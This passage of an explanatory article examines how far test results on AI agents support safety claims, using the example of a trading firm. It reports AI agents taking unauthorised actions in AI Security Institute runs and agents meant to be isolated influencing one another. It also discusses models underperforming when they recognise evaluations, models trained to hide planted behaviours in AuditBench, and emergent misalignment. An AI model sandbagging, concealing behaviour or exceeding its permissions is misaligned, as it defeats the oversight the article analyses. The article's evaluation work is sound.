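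Repeating the whole test until it comes out clean causes a different problem. An agent that fails one request in 100 has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 requests without a failure. If the firm makes an adjustment that doesn't help after each failed set and tries again, it has an even chance of a clean set within 14 attempts. It should therefore report the failed sets too. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a bound on the probability that the next input will reveal a failure nobody has yet seen. The bound remains valid however long testing goes on, so testers can stop as soon as it drops below their threshold. It also assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one unchanging source.

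### Attackers who look for the worst case

Random testing estimates the average failure rate on requests like those in the test, but an attacker can adapt and needs only one wording that works. If one wording in 10,000 gets a forbidden order through, 300 randomly chosen requests will miss it 97% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day.

Hiring attackers is the obvious remedy, but it changes how trials are counted. If an expert sends 100 probes and adjusts each one based on the last reply, the probes depend on one another and together count as one trial. A second trial would require a new operator, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over. Kaur considers counting the probes separately the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favour.

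A single campaign can still provide strong evidence. In an invented example, Kaur's attackers succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so they are nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. If they succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, the ratio would be only 1.5. Their success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone does not show how strong the evidence is.

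To measure that rate, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. The trading firm could make a copy of its agent with a hole in its permissions and see how often the attackers find it. If they usually miss the hole, their failure to find one in the real agent is weak evidence that none exists. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

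### Models that recognise a test

If the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the firm's 300 refusals would put an upper bound only on its failure rate in tests it can recognise. Sending 3,000 more requests of the same sort would measure that rate more precisely, but wouldn't show how often the agent fails when it doesn't recognise a test.

Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. The positive control may then mislead too, because testers may easily find the flaw in the reference copy while the real agent hides it. Combining several kinds of test may not solve the problem either. If a model chooses one strategy when it recognises an evaluation, every result depends on that choice, and the tests no longer provide independent evidence.

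This can matter even when an agent isn't deceptive. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on command-line tasks with a gate that could block risky actions. When they announced the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up in 181 of 400 episodes, more often than predicted from records of unannounced runs. When the gate was present but unannounced, the agent's behaviour was consistent with the prediction. The agent was not trying to evade oversight and may only have become more cautious, but a test that announced the gate would still have given the wrong picture of how it works without the notice.

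Zhao, Xu and colleagues conclude that test evidence carries over only to cues that occurred in the test. The firm could therefore mix test requests into ordinary work, with the same senders, format and hours, and check whether the refusal rate stays the same.

### Evidence that is sound but no longer fits

The firm may do all this well and still have evidence about yesterday's situation. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, which proposes a system for adjusting an agent's permissions as circumstances change, separates valid evidence from applicable evidence. A piece of evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

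$$\text{Valid}(e, t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the present state of the system and its surroundings. "Valid" has a narrower meaning here than it does for psychologists, and concerns whether the evidence itself is sound. Applicability is whether sound evidence still fits the present system, version and setting.

Shajari gives the example of a trading agent evaluated under certain assumptions about volatility, liquidity and market data quality. A severe disruption then makes those assumptions false. The model, strategy and credentials haven't changed, and the old results are still accurate, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade alone. Its operator might cut its limits, require human approval or let it only make recommendations.

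*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own results, which bound the probability that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. The bounds depend on assumptions about how an audit's results carry over to other conditions, and the audit doesn't test those assumptions. According to the paper, the main risk is that people will quote the bounds as unconditional claims of safety.

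### From the sandbox to live use

Moving from a test environment to real work is the most common change of condition. A formal result in Kaur's paper shows that passing a test puts no upper bound on how often an agent fails in live use, unless a further assumption links the test requests to the live ones. For example, if all of an agent's failures occur on a kind of request that the test almost never includes and live users almost always send, the agent could pass a long test and still fail nearly every time in use.

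Kaur also measured how different the two sets can be by comparing two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against each other but only about 0.057 against the real queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and these benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks. It is unknown whether they do, because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

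For a more practical rule, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, arrange tests of agents that help run online services on a ladder:

1. Static data, which supports only offline analysis.
2. Replay of past incidents, which adds realistic cases but benefits from hindsight.
3. A sandbox, where the agent uses tools and tries to repair faults in a controlled copy of the system.
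4. Shadow mode, where the agent watches live incidents but can't change anything.
5. A "canary" release, where the agent takes narrow, reversible actions on the real system.

No claim may go higher than the highest rung tested. This applies to each component separately, so a company that uses a data collector in production can't cite that experience for a diagnostic model it has tested only offline. Of the 22 systems that Zhao, Qian and colleagues audited, only two could change anything in the systems they managed. Neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in production, which the survey requires for a claim about outcomes.

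The rule sets an upper limit, and the lower rungs are still needed even when a test reaches a high one. Three weeks of live trading is a short sample for judging profits, and it may contain no forbidden requests, in which case the sandbox remains the firm's best evidence about refusals. Attacks that could do serious damage also belong in the sandbox.

The ladder also helps interpret bad results. The UK AI Security Institute's agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, this is compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15% under the same conditions, with internet access on and cyber classifiers off. For deployed systems, the result refutes any claim that such agents never take unauthorised action when a route is open. It also gives operators a reason to test the barriers that the institute removed, but it does not provide a failure rate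 for products that keep them.

Eurasia Review adds that the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. This is another report of zero events, and its value depends on how thorough the search was. By contrast, Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that several of the unintended actions it described in its own models occurred during regular use, though it said those cases had minimal real-world impact.

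### From one agent or attempt to many

A test of one agent making one attempt can greatly understate the risk from many attempts. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, first considers a single agent that may keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of ending in an action outside the agent's permitted scope and a 1% chance of legitimate success, and otherwise the agent tries again. The chance of an out-of-scope action within ten attempts is about 9%. If the trading firm gave its agent one try at each forbidden request, the 300 refusals don't cover an agent that keeps working on a problem overnight.

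For $N$ separate agents, each with probability $F$ of acting out of scope, the probability that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1-F)^N$$

If $F$ is one in 1,000 and there are 1,200 agents, this probability is about 70%. The formula assumes that the agents fail independently. If they don't, the probability can be anywhere from $F$ to $NF$ (or to 1, if $NF$ is larger than 1), which in this example is 0.1% to 100%. Keeping the agents apart doesn't guarantee independence, because copies of the same model may fail in the same way when they face the same difficulty.

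Zhao, Xu and colleagues observed this kind of dependence in a small experiment in which one agent worked on a task and a second then took over its files. Both agents broke the rules in the same run four times as often as their separate rates would predict if they were independent. Testing the second agent alone, however, overstated the danger. It caused harm in 17.8% of runs when it started with clean files, but in only 11.5% when it inherited the first agent's work.

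In the Hugging Face case, the agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate didn't stay separate. This is strong evidence against assuming that agents are independent because they were meant to be, so a company that deploys many agents at once needs to test whether they are actually isolated. But the case, which involved research systems with reduced safeguards, doesn't give a failure rate for single agents. Because the agents influenced one another, the roughly 700 attackers among 1,200 agents are statistically closer to one trial with one very bad result than to 700 failures in 1,200 trials.

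Bouke audited 22 incident reports and found that in 20 the environment had allowed an out-of-scope action to take effect. This shows that an agent's persistence and a weak boundary often combine to cause trouble, but not how often boundaries are weak, because an attempt that a boundary blocks is less likely to become a public incident. To separate the two causes, testers would have to record blocked attempts as well as successful ones.

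### From the old version to the new

Suppose the firm tightens a guardrail or its supplier replaces the model. Running every test again is expensive, so the firm would like to know how much of the old record it can keep. Zhao, Xu and colleagues work this out for an agent whose actions pass through a monitor, which scores their risk, and a gate, which acts on the score. They take each recorded episode and calculate what the new gate would have done at every step, up to the first point where it would have acted differently from the old one. There are three possible results:

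- The new gate never acts differently. The old record then settles what happens.
- The new gate ends the episode. The record settles what happened before the stop, and the company has to state in advance how it will value what follows (for example, as a failed task with no further harm).
- The new gate refuses an action but lets the agent try again. The agent is now in a situation that the record doesn't contain. The company needs similar cases from the logs, a new run from a saved copy of that moment, or a range wide enough to cover every possible outcome.

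The method assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent doesn't anticipate the new gate. It also depends on what the company recorded. Suppose the monitor scores four actions at 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the new gate stops anything above 0.94. The gate would end the episode before the third action. If the log records only that harm occurred somewhere in the episode, nobody can tell whether the gate would have prevented it. In one comparison, Zhao, Xu and colleagues could show that harm stayed below 6.4% when the log recorded harm step by step, but only below 15.9% when it did not.

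Their main experiment used 7,200 recorded episodes to assess two gates that let the agent try again. They would approve a gate only if harm was at most 25% and task success was at least 37%.

| | Harm range from old logs | Estimate after reruns | Harm in live runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Reject |
| Gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

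The old logs weren't enough to make either decision. Rerunning only the episodes that the new gates would have interrupted led to the same decisions as the live runs. The reruns took about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to decide both cases, although the size of that live test was worked out afterward. A simpler method, which counted every refusal as if it had ended the episode, would have led to wrongly approving the first gate.

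Replacing the model was much harder. The new model reproduced none of 99 recorded episodes, whereas the old model reproduced all of them when given the same inputs and random seeds. The old logs therefore couldn't show whether the new model's harm rate was better or worse. These were small tests with honest agents from one family of models, mostly in a command-line sandbox, so a replacement model might reproduce some episodes in other settings.

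For the trading firm, the answer depends on what produced the 300 refusals. If a rule in the harness blocked every forbidden order and the supplier has replaced only the model, the firm can easily send the old orders through the unchanged rule again. It would still have to check whether the new model finds other routes to the broker. If the old model refused the orders itself, the firm has no refusals from the new one and needs to run the test again.

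## When evidence for one property supports another

Evidence that an agent has one property sometimes supports the claim that it has another. The trading firm has 300 clean refusals but only one clean shutdown drill, so instead of running more drills, it may want to treat the agent's reliable respect for its permissions as evidence that it will also stop when told to. Whether the refusals support that claim depends largely on how often an agent that fails to stop would still pass the permissions test, which the firm hasn't measured.

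### How far a result should change the firm's mind

A result supports a claim only so far as it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. If $C$ is the claim and $E$ the result, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The fraction on the far right is the likelihood ratio. The firm multiplies its earlier odds on the claim by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the test result looks.

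Here is a case with invented numbers. Before any testing, the firm gives a probability of 0.70 to the claim that its agent stops completely when told to. The agent then passes the permissions test. An agent that stops completely would pass with probability 0.95. One that doesn't would pass with probability 0.90, because most faults in stopping have nothing to do with permissions. The firm's new probability is

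$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.95}{0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.90} \approx 0.71$$

Suppose the firm runs a direct stop test instead. As before, an agent that stops completely passes with probability 0.95, but one that doesn't passes with probability 0.10. A pass raises the firm's probability that the agent stops completely from 0.70 to about 0.96.

Good agents pass both tests equally often, so the difference comes entirely from the bad ones. Forty-two independent passes of the permissions test would provide as much evidence as one pass of the stop test. But the firm can't get independent passes by repeating the test, because an agent with a sound permissions gate and a broken stop switch will pass every time.

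The firm would learn more from a failed permissions test than from a passed one. An agent that stops completely fails the test with probability 0.05, and one that doesn't fails it with probability 0.10, so a failure lowers the probability that the agent stops completely from 0.70 to about 0.54. Passing a test of one property can therefore provide nearly no evidence of another, even when failing it would be a good reason for concern.

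The required probability depends on the cost of a mistake. Under Kaur's decision rule, a company should deploy a system only if the odds that it is unsafe are no greater than the cost of a needless delay divided by the cost of an unsafe deployment. If deploying an agent that won't stop would cost the trading firm 100 times as much as a needless delay, the firm needs a probability of about 0.99 that the agent will stop. Raising the probability from 0.70 to 0.99 requires a likelihood ratio of about 43. One direct stop test provides only 9.5, but two independent ones provide about 90.

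In practice, nobody knows these probabilities to two decimal places. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* asks the same question about each piece of evidence, but gives no point estimates in its main text because the figures would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlap, and the main disputes are about what the tests measure and whether the results carry over to deployment. The reviewers still reached useful verdicts in words. For example, they judged that the tests of situational awareness moderately confirmed the narrow claim that current models don't reliably show the particular behaviours those tests cover. Rough numbers are useful mainly because a tester has to say how a bad system would have done in order to estimate them.

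### Four links between properties

The firm's figure of 0.90 assumes that permissions and stopping are largely unrelated. Four kinds of link could make this assumption wrong, and each needs its own evidence.

One property may be part of another. Stopping an agent completely, for example, includes revoking its access, halting its process and cancelling any orders it has already sent. If revocation fails, the agent has not stopped completely, so a successful revocation rules out one way of failing. Suppose the firm gives each of the three parts a 0.89 probability of working and treats them as independent. The probability of a complete stop is then about 0.70, and confirming revocation beyond doubt raises it to about 0.79. To justify this inference, the firm has to write down what "stops completely" includes and check that it tested that exact part. The inference fails if the test revoked one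 password while the agent held another, or if the firm tested an idle agent and the claim is about a busy one.

Two properties may also rest on the same component. If the stop command works by telling the permissions gate to reject everything, a permissions test also checks part of what stopping depends on. Suppose 60% of the agents that fail to stop have a faulty gate, and the permissions test misses such a fault 10% of the time. The other 40% have faults elsewhere and still pass 90% of the time. An agent that doesn't stop would then pass with probability 0.42 instead of 0.90, and a pass would raise the firm's probability that the agent stops from 0.70 to about 0.84. An engineer can check for this link by tracing both functions through the code, then disabling the gate in a sandbox to see whether both fail. The link would not hold if a second route to the broker bypassed the gate. Where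 it holds, the firm can't count permissions and stopping as independent protections, since one fault could remove both.

A third possibility is that both results reflect the supplier's general competence. A supplier that built a careful permissions gate probably took care over the stop switch too. The firm could check whether past products that passed one test were also more likely to pass the other. But if its 0.70 already includes the supplier's reputation, the firm would be counting the same evidence twice. The inference also fails if the supplier put its effort into whatever customers usually test.

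Finally, both behaviours may express one underlying disposition. A model that refuses forbidden requests because it generally defers to the people in charge might stop for the same reason. This link would be supported if the two behaviours varied together across many models, and if training that changed one also changed the other. The link does not hold if the refusals came from a guardrail, or if the model learned to refuse without learning to defer. Researchers have studied this link more than the other three.

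### The case for a shared disposition

The best-known evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time on new examples. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or suggesting that a bored user try taking expired medicines. The original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

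Control experiments by Betley and colleagues make it unlikely that fine-tuning on code alone caused the misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model responds to the intent implied by the examples. In other studies they review, training models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice produced misalignment rates of up to 40%.

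Later work offers reasons why behaviours might change together. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes studies that traced the effect to "persona features", patterns inside a model that correspond to a kind of character. It also cites a finding that models learn a broadly bad character more easily than bad behaviour in one area only. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal changes that fine-tuning caused on training prompts and on unrelated test questions, and found moderate to high overlap.

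Evidence also comes from models that nobody had deliberately made worse. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty under pressure, accepting correction and resisting manipulation. Of the correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, with a mean of 0.54. A single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation in scores, and the next for only 7.8%. Petrova and Burden compare this to the general factor in human intelligence testing, and suggest that a model's general score might predict how it will do on untested behaviours.

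If they are right, the model's refusals at the trading firm are a small sample of its character, which also affects whether it stops when told to. The firm might then learn something about dozens of behaviours by testing a few.

### Does one good result vouch for the rest?

The original experiments contain a counterexample. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with "jailbroken" models, which they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests but misbehaved elsewhere, while the jailbroken models complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models would therefore have passed a test made up of harmful requests, and the jailbroken models would have failed it, even though the insecure-code models were more broadly misaligned. The trading firm's test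 of 300 requests has much the same form.

A larger study suggests that such splits are common. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, which gave them 104 fine-tuned models. They measured eight behaviours using 3,202 test items, and left out any item on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour $b$ they calculated

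$$\Delta_b = \frac{r'_b - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

where $r_b$ is the rate of bad responses before fine-tuning and $r'_b$ the rate afterwards. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The average was 0.233 for the 104 models and −0.023 for controls that had learned from harmless answers, so the content of the answers seems to have caused most of the change.

Domingues and colleagues then compared these profiles with the single score most earlier studies report, the share of misaligned answers to eight standard questions. The single score tracked the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what chance variation in the test items would produce. In 68% of the pairs, at least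 one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

Deception was especially hard to predict from the single score. Google's Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of only 0.079 across the eight behaviours but a shift of 0.425 on deception. The deception figure makes the change look larger than it was, because the model already gave deceptive responses about 70% of the time and the rate rose by only about 12 percentage points. Even so, someone who saw only its results on hallucination or dangerous content would have missed the rise in deception, because those results hardly changed.

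The profiles of different models became more alike when overall misalignment was high, and differed most at low and moderate scores. A developer claiming that a model is safe will normally point to a low score, so this pattern makes it harder to use one good result as evidence for other properties. The study is limited because language models graded the responses and the researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

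Researchers also disagree about whether there is one general factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. One of the three, strictness in refusing, was almost unrelated to the factor behind TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common falsehoods. Desai and colleagues found something similar in answers to individual test items. For capability benchmarks with the same label, one shared trait predicted a model's answers about as well as a separate trait for each benchmark, but for safety benchmarks the separate traits did better.

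Petrova and Burden's result may differ partly because of their method. They wrote all their scenarios to one general design and used one model as the judge, which tends to make scores agree (a problem of discriminant validity), whereas the eight benchmarks came from different sources. They also had fewer models than behaviours, and say that the factor may not be stable. Scores on the general factor correlated at 0.72 with a standard index of capability, so about half of the variation in "alignment" overlapped with capability. Petrova and Burden add that developers may apply similar training to many behaviours at once. The correlation between behaviours would then reflect what developers do, and a model trained differently might not follow the pattern.

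Thirty-six of the 37 behaviours rose with the general factor, but self-preservation did not. This exception is the most relevant result for the trading firm because a model that tries to preserve itself may resist being stopped. Self-preservation had a loading of −0.113, so the general factor accounted for only about 1% of its variation. The firm would therefore be relying on a factor that had almost no value for predicting this behaviour.

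The cause of emergent misalignment is also unsettled. In *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes misalignment in human terms, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data and still found misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers in one case and 4.52% in another. An earlier study had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately insecure code. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues say their results can't distinguish a change of persona from weakened guardrails or a loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reproduced the basic effect but found it more brittle than earlier papers implied. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase the effect almost immediately. The paper suggests that some of the reported misalignment may come from quirks of the datasets and evaluations. If so, a shared disposition is a weaker reason to treat evidence for one property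 as evidence for another, because the disposition may not be stable enough to predict much.

Even if the correlation were real and stable, proper refusal would be only limited evidence that the firm's agent stops properly. Suppose 70% of agents refuse properly, 70% stop properly, and the correlation between the two properties is 0.54, using Petrova and Burden's average. Among agents that refuse properly, about 86% would then stop properly. That improves on 70% and is useful when a direct test is impossible, but about one in seven of these agents would still fail to stop properly. Proper refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 as evidence of proper stopping, compared with 9.5 for the direct stop test, and the 2.7 assumes that the firm knows for certain that its agent refuses properly.

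All these studies are about what models tend to say and do, so they provide little evidence about mechanisms. A cooperative model can't make a broken switch work or recall an order that has reached the broker, and a badly behaved one will still stop trading if the firm cuts off every account it can use. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on eight properties related to loss of control but did not model how the properties combine, so their ratings can't establish a link between behavior and mechanisms.

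Emergent misalignment is more useful as a warning. If the firm's supplier fine-tunes the model for a narrow purpose and one behaviour gets worse, others may have too, so the firm has good reason to repeat tests that seem unrelated to the change.

### Estimating the false-pass rate with planted faults

Positive controls, the deliberately flawed copies that can check a team of attackers, could also replace the firm's guess of 0.90 with a measurement. One copy might keep a working password after the stop command, and another might leave orders waiting in a queue. The share of flawed copies that pass the firm's test estimates the test's false-pass rate. The firm also needs sound copies to check that the test doesn't fail everything. Kaur considers the pass rate for sound systems harder to estimate than the rate for flawed ones when the question is whether a model is acceptably safe. It should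 be easier to estimate for a stop switch, since engineers can inspect a working one.

A handful of copies gives only a rough estimate of the false-pass rate. If two of 20 faulty agents pass the direct stop test, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. At the upper end, passing the test would raise the firm's 0.70 to only about 0.87. The faults must also resemble those the real agent might have. A stop test that catches every missing password check may still be poor at catching queued orders.

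Researchers have planted faults in models to measure how well audits of the models' behaviour find them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. In each attempt, an AI investigator questioned a model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

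With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most effective extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The table shows how strongly finding nothing would support the claim that a model has no hidden behaviour. It starts from a probability of 0.70 and makes the generous assumption that the investigator never raises a false alarm.

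| Audit | Missed the planted behaviour | Likelihood ratio of a clean audit, at best | 0.70 becomes, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, all models | 64.5% | 1.6 | 0.78 |
| Best extra tool, all models | 42.0% | 2.4 | 0.85 |
| Best extra tool, on the models it suited best | 13.4% | 7.5 | 0.95 |

The last row covers models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that learned from example conversations. Nobody can say in advance which group a naturally occurring fault would resemble, so an auditor who quotes the 13.4% for an ordinary model is assuming the favourable case, in which the fault resembles behaviour learned from documents.

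Sheshadri and colleagues set out to compare auditing tools, and their figures are not false-pass rates for companies' pre-release audits. Their investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might find more. On the other hand, it had the information that a behaviour had been planted, which a real auditor lacks. It also always made ten guesses, so the experiment can't show how often it would have flagged a sound model. Such false alarms would make a clean audit weaker evidence than the table suggests.

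Even with the same tools, one investigator's false-pass rate varied with the property it was testing. Using ordinary chat, it missed a hidden concern for animal welfare in 4 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to users in 47 of 64. When it could also read transcripts from a separate auditing program, it missed animal welfare in 27 runs and deference in 23. If the trading firm plants faults in its agent's permissions and catches nearly all of them, it has measured how well its permissions test detects those faults, but it would need to plant faults in the mechanism for stopping the agent to put a number on a claim about stopping.

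## What a permissions test shows

A permissions test checks whether a system refuses requests outside an agent's authority and allows those inside it. The trading firm's test checked only refusals, because all 300 requests were forbidden. How the firm grants authority and where it enforces the limits determine what a better test could show.

### How permissions work

Suppose the firm allows its agent to buy and sell listed shares in orders of up to $10,000. The software that enforces this rule must identify which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. Identity alone isn't enough to determine what the agent may do, because the supplier can replace the model without changing the account name.

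Two principles from computer security help the firm decide what to allow. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. Ng and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes code but can't release it to live systems. Under default denial, the system refuses any action that nobody has expressly allowed, including actions the rules don't mention.

An agent may be able to do things it isn't permitted to do. For example, a broker may offer the firm's account a large loan even though the firm has forbidden the agent to borrow. Instructions in a prompt don't enforce a limit. As Shajari points out, a model instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to write a valid order, so something other than the model has to block the order.

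That check belongs at the last point where software can still stop the action. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this point the execution boundary. An earlier check may be out of date by the time the action takes effect. In one of Shajari's examples, the system approves an order and places it in a queue. The agent's trading limit then falls, but the program processing the queue still treats the order as approved and sends it. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and attaching the current number to every approval. If that number is out of date when the order reaches the boundary, the order needs a new approval.

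### What a good test includes

Wu and colleagues wrote a specification for such a boundary and tested it on financial transfers. The boundary checks the final action, including its exact amount and recipient, rather than the plan it came from. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence never counts towards approval. Day-to-day policies can add conditions to the basic policy but can't weaken it, and each grant of authority can be used only once.

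These requirements suggest several cases that the trading firm left out. A fuller test might include the following requests.

| Request | Correct response | What a wrong response would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Buy $5,000 of a permitted share | Allow | The system blocks legitimate work |
| Buy $50,000 of the same share | Refuse | The limit on order size doesn't work |
| Trade a product the rules never mention | Refuse | Gaps in the rules act as permissions |
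| Change the amount after approval, then send the order | Refuse | An approval isn't tied to the exact order |
| Use one approval for two orders | Allow one | The agent can reuse approvals |
| Send an order approved before the firm cut the limit | Refuse | Old approvals outlast the authority behind them |
| Send an ordinary order when market data is out of date | Refuse, or ask a person | The system ignores changed conditions |

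Timing needs its own tests, because a boundary that handles requests correctly one at a time may fail when several arrive together. In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues made 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, they tried to use a grant and revoke it at the same time, and every trial ended in a valid state. Another 34 fixed cases and 15 checks on altered actions and the life of a grant gave the specified results.

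Wu and colleagues claim only that this part of their specification can run as intended. They don't claim that the rules reflect what a person really wanted, that the evidence is true, that every route to the outside world passes through the boundary, or that permitted actions turn out well.

### Tests of a trading agent with changing permissions

Shajari's prototype can reduce and later restore a trading agent's authority. The agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) sets the maximum authority. The system then works out how much of that authority the current evidence justifies, counting only evidence that is valid and applicable.

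A trading profile defines the terms used in the rules. It lists actions, such as proposing, placing and cancelling orders, and types of limit, such as the value of an order, the loss in a day or the number of orders in a given period. It distinguishes simulation, paper trading (with pretend money) and live trading, and defines five levels of autonomy. At the second level, for example, the agent may analyse and propose trades but not carry them out, while at the fourth it may trade on its own within its limits.

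Shajari built the prototype on an open-source trading project and connected it to a simulated broker. The tests covered six scenarios:

- The system let through an order for Nvidia shares, which the rules allowed. It refused an options order, because the agent's permission covered only shares, and a trade in a structured derivative, because the rules didn't mention that action at all.
- A new model replaced the one that the evidence was about, and the system reduced the agent's authority.
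- The market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated. The agent had been free to place live orders of up to $10,000, under a ceiling of $30,000. The system ended its live trading, cut the limit to $1,000 and allowed it only to propose orders. When the market returned to normal, the system restored its authority.
- Two policies responded to the same evidence and the same market change. The cautious policy ended live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000.
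- A change to the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect on the agent's authority.
- The system approved an order and then reduced the agent's authority. When the agent tried to use the old approval, a local gateway rejected it before anything reached the simulated broker.

All 48 tests of the trading profile and its scenarios passed, as did 25 tests of the underlying mechanism. The rule of three, which would put the failure rate below about 6%, doesn't apply here because Shajari chose the scenarios to exercise particular mechanisms rather than sampling requests or market events at random. The same project produced the framework, the software and the tests. Shajari therefore presents the results as evidence that the prototype behaves as specified, not as an estimate of how often it would make wrong decisions in the field.

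Shajari also states that the tests don't show that the rules capture every condition relevant to the safety, security or risk of trading. For example, both policies passed, although one stopped live trading in an unfamiliar market and the other allowed it to continue. The tests show that the system followed each policy, but a firm can't use them to determine which policy was prudent.

Shajari simplified conditions outside the software too, feeding each market change directly into the system. The tests therefore don't measure how long the system would take to detect a real disruption. Until it did, the old authority would remain in force. Shajari also assumed that the agent couldn't bypass the gateway or alter the rules.

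### Proving that a guardrail ran

Even if the trading firm has tested its guardrail thoroughly, a client who uses the agent over the internet can't see whether the guardrail was on for a particular answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address this problem with a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a computer that can vouch for the program running inside it. The process has four steps:

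1. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a wrapper program and loads it into the protected area, which records a digital fingerprint of the program.
2. The developer loads the private agent. The wrapper controls everything that goes into the agent and comes out of it.
3. When a user asks for proof of a response, the protected area signs a document containing the program's fingerprint and a second fingerprint of the user's input and the response.
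4. The user works out what both fingerprints should be, using the public code and the conversation, and checks them along with the signature.

The agent's own code stays secret. If the developer alters the guardrail or edits the response afterwards, the fingerprints won't match. Jin and colleagues simulated both kinds of tampering and also corrupted the signed document, and the check detected all 210 attempts. The user still has to trust the cloud provider that runs the protected hardware.

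Running inside the protected area made the guardrail and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Producing the signed document added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run the same agent.

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety, because a guardrail can run exactly as declared and still make mistakes. In their tests, the content filter Llama Guard 3 passed 46% of unsafe content and 89% of safe content. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9 in favour of the content being safe, even with proof that the filter ran.

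A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and find ways to get harmful content past it. Jin and colleagues imagine a financial news agent that shows users a valid proof while giving them misleading advice. The wrapper might have a flaw that lets the agent avoid the guardrail. But the proof does rule out that the developer quietly skipped or changed the guardrail, which is useful to a client who has no other way to check.

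### Four inferences from a pass

Suppose the trading firm runs the fuller test and its agent passes. The firm may be tempted to draw four further conclusions.

Passing a permissions test doesn't show that an agent will use its permissions harmlessly. A rule on order size allows a reckless $9,000 order as well as a sensible one, and a permitted order may still break market rules. *MobileGrail* (2026), which proposes guardrails for agents that operate phones, treats authorisation and safety as separate requirements. A user's permission doesn't override the safety policy, so some messages remain unsafe to send even when the user has chosen both the words and the recipient. A pass can support a claim that the harm is limited in size, provided the rules cover totals, since a $10,000 cap on each order doesn't stop an agent from placing 200 orders.

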